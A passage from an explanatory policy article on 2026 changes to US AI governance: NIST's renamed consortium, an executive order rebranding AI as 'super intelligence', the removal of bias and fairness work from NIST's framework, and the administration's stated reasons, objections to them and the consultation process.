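The consortium is a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that helps NIST develop ways to measure AI. The National reports that NIST renamed it to reflect "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption. Six task groups will work on measurement science and evaluation, and the consortium will continue "some of its previous work". NIST also invited new members to apply.

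An earlier change attracted less notice, but it would have hurt a researcher studying the hiring tool's bias more than the later name change. In March 2025, a year before the renaming, Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a new cooperation agreement. The agreement asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" and no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills they should contribute. The previous agreement had encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth. It had also covered tools for tracking where content came from, which the new one left out.

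### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

President Trump announced "super intelligence" as the new term for AI on 22 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, reported that official documents would use it. The White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the White House as explaining that current technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when people first spoke of artificial intelligence.

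The order changes the name "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" but keeps the definition Congress had already written: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. In federal usage, the new term therefore covers even a hiring tool that ranks applicants with an ordinary statistical model.

Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, explains that laws still use the old term, AI, and that agencies need not rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents. A company may therefore read about super intelligence (SI) in a federal notice and about AI in the law behind it. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI and any changes to the statutes.

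NIST adopted the term quickly. It last edited its main web page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. It went further than the order required with a project of its cybersecurity centre. The project's page, NCCoE's *Cyber SI Profile*, describes working sessions held in spring 2026 as sessions on the "Cyber SI Profile", though NIST was still calling it the Cyber AI Profile in March. By November, CAISI had become CAISSI.

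Other departments have been less consistent. Giella found that a State Department page introduced a programme as a super intelligence effort, then used "AI" four times. In a Department of Energy announcement about super intelligence, half of the 12 science projects still had "AI" in their names.

None of this requires anyone to test for a different harm, but it makes documents harder to compare. Outside the order, superintelligence usually means an ability far beyond that of the best human minds. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has said Congress will reserve the term for models at or close to that level. In December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. A ban that used the order's definition would cover spam filters and the hiring tool. The day after Trump signed the order, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using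 "artificial intelligence".

### Reasons and objections

The Trump administration has defended its changes mainly on grounds of ideological neutrality, innovation and national security.

On the day it published the Action Plan, the White House issued the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when asked for pictures of them. The administration is therefore adding political slant as a harm while removing others.

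The example describes a real failure, since a system asked for a picture of the American founders should not return a group of people who look nothing like them. But NIST already covers that under "valid and reliable", and deleting Govern 3 would not make the pictures more accurate. CDT objected that the government should not insist that AI models follow its preferred view of reality. The usual objection to official definitions of misinformation is that officials can be wrong. That objection applies equally when officials decide which models seek the truth, which makes the administration's position awkward.

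Promoting innovation is a weaker reason for editing the AI RMF than for repealing a rule. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet from June, presents the Action Plan as a way to find and remove "onerous regulations". Removing a passage from a voluntary framework doesn't remove any legal duty, though it could save some companies work, because customers and state laws refer to the framework. In the same fact sheet, the administration promises to deploy "the best and safest tech", so it doesn't object to every use of the word "safety".

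The security argument applies better to the institutes. Few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, because this may require classified knowledge and access to the model before release, but many more can check whether it treats job applicants equally. An institute with limited staff could reasonably concentrate on tests that few others can run, as long as someone else tests for bias. Others seem less certain to do that testing in the United States, where federal enforcement against discrimination has weakened.

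In Britain, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias from the renamed institute's scope. A researcher who worked with the US institute told Wired that ignoring these problems could let algorithms discriminate unchecked. Neither showed that the changes had made a particular model more biased. That would be hard to show, because an institute that stops running a test has no later results to compare with the earlier ones.

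### Consultation and instruction

NIST developed the original framework through a public process. It published a request for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. It then posted the comments on its website.

NIST took comments on the profile, but no trade union submitted any, and NIST turned down major requests from MIRI, SIIA and EPIC. Anyone can still read what those groups asked for and compare it with what NIST did. The public has no such record for the line in the Action Plan, including who proposed the three subjects, what evidence they had or which passages of the framework they objected to.

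An elected government is entitled to set priorities for its agencies, and politicians were involved from the start. Congress ordered NIST to write the AI RMF, and President Biden ordered the companion on generative AI. But they mostly assigned a topic and let NIST decide which risks to include, while the Action Plan specifies what NIST must remove. Issuing an instruction like this is much faster than running a consultation, but a later president can reverse it just as fast, which is a drawback for companies that organise years of risk assessments around the framework.

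NIST still asks for comments on other documents. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, including agents, and invited comments until 18 December. It is also taking comments on its draft about uplift. NIST could likewise publish the revised AI RMF as a draft for comment before making it final. Commenters would be unlikely to persuade NIST to keep Govern 3, but they could point out any passages on fairness or environmental damage that NIST had removed even though the instruction doesn't mention them.
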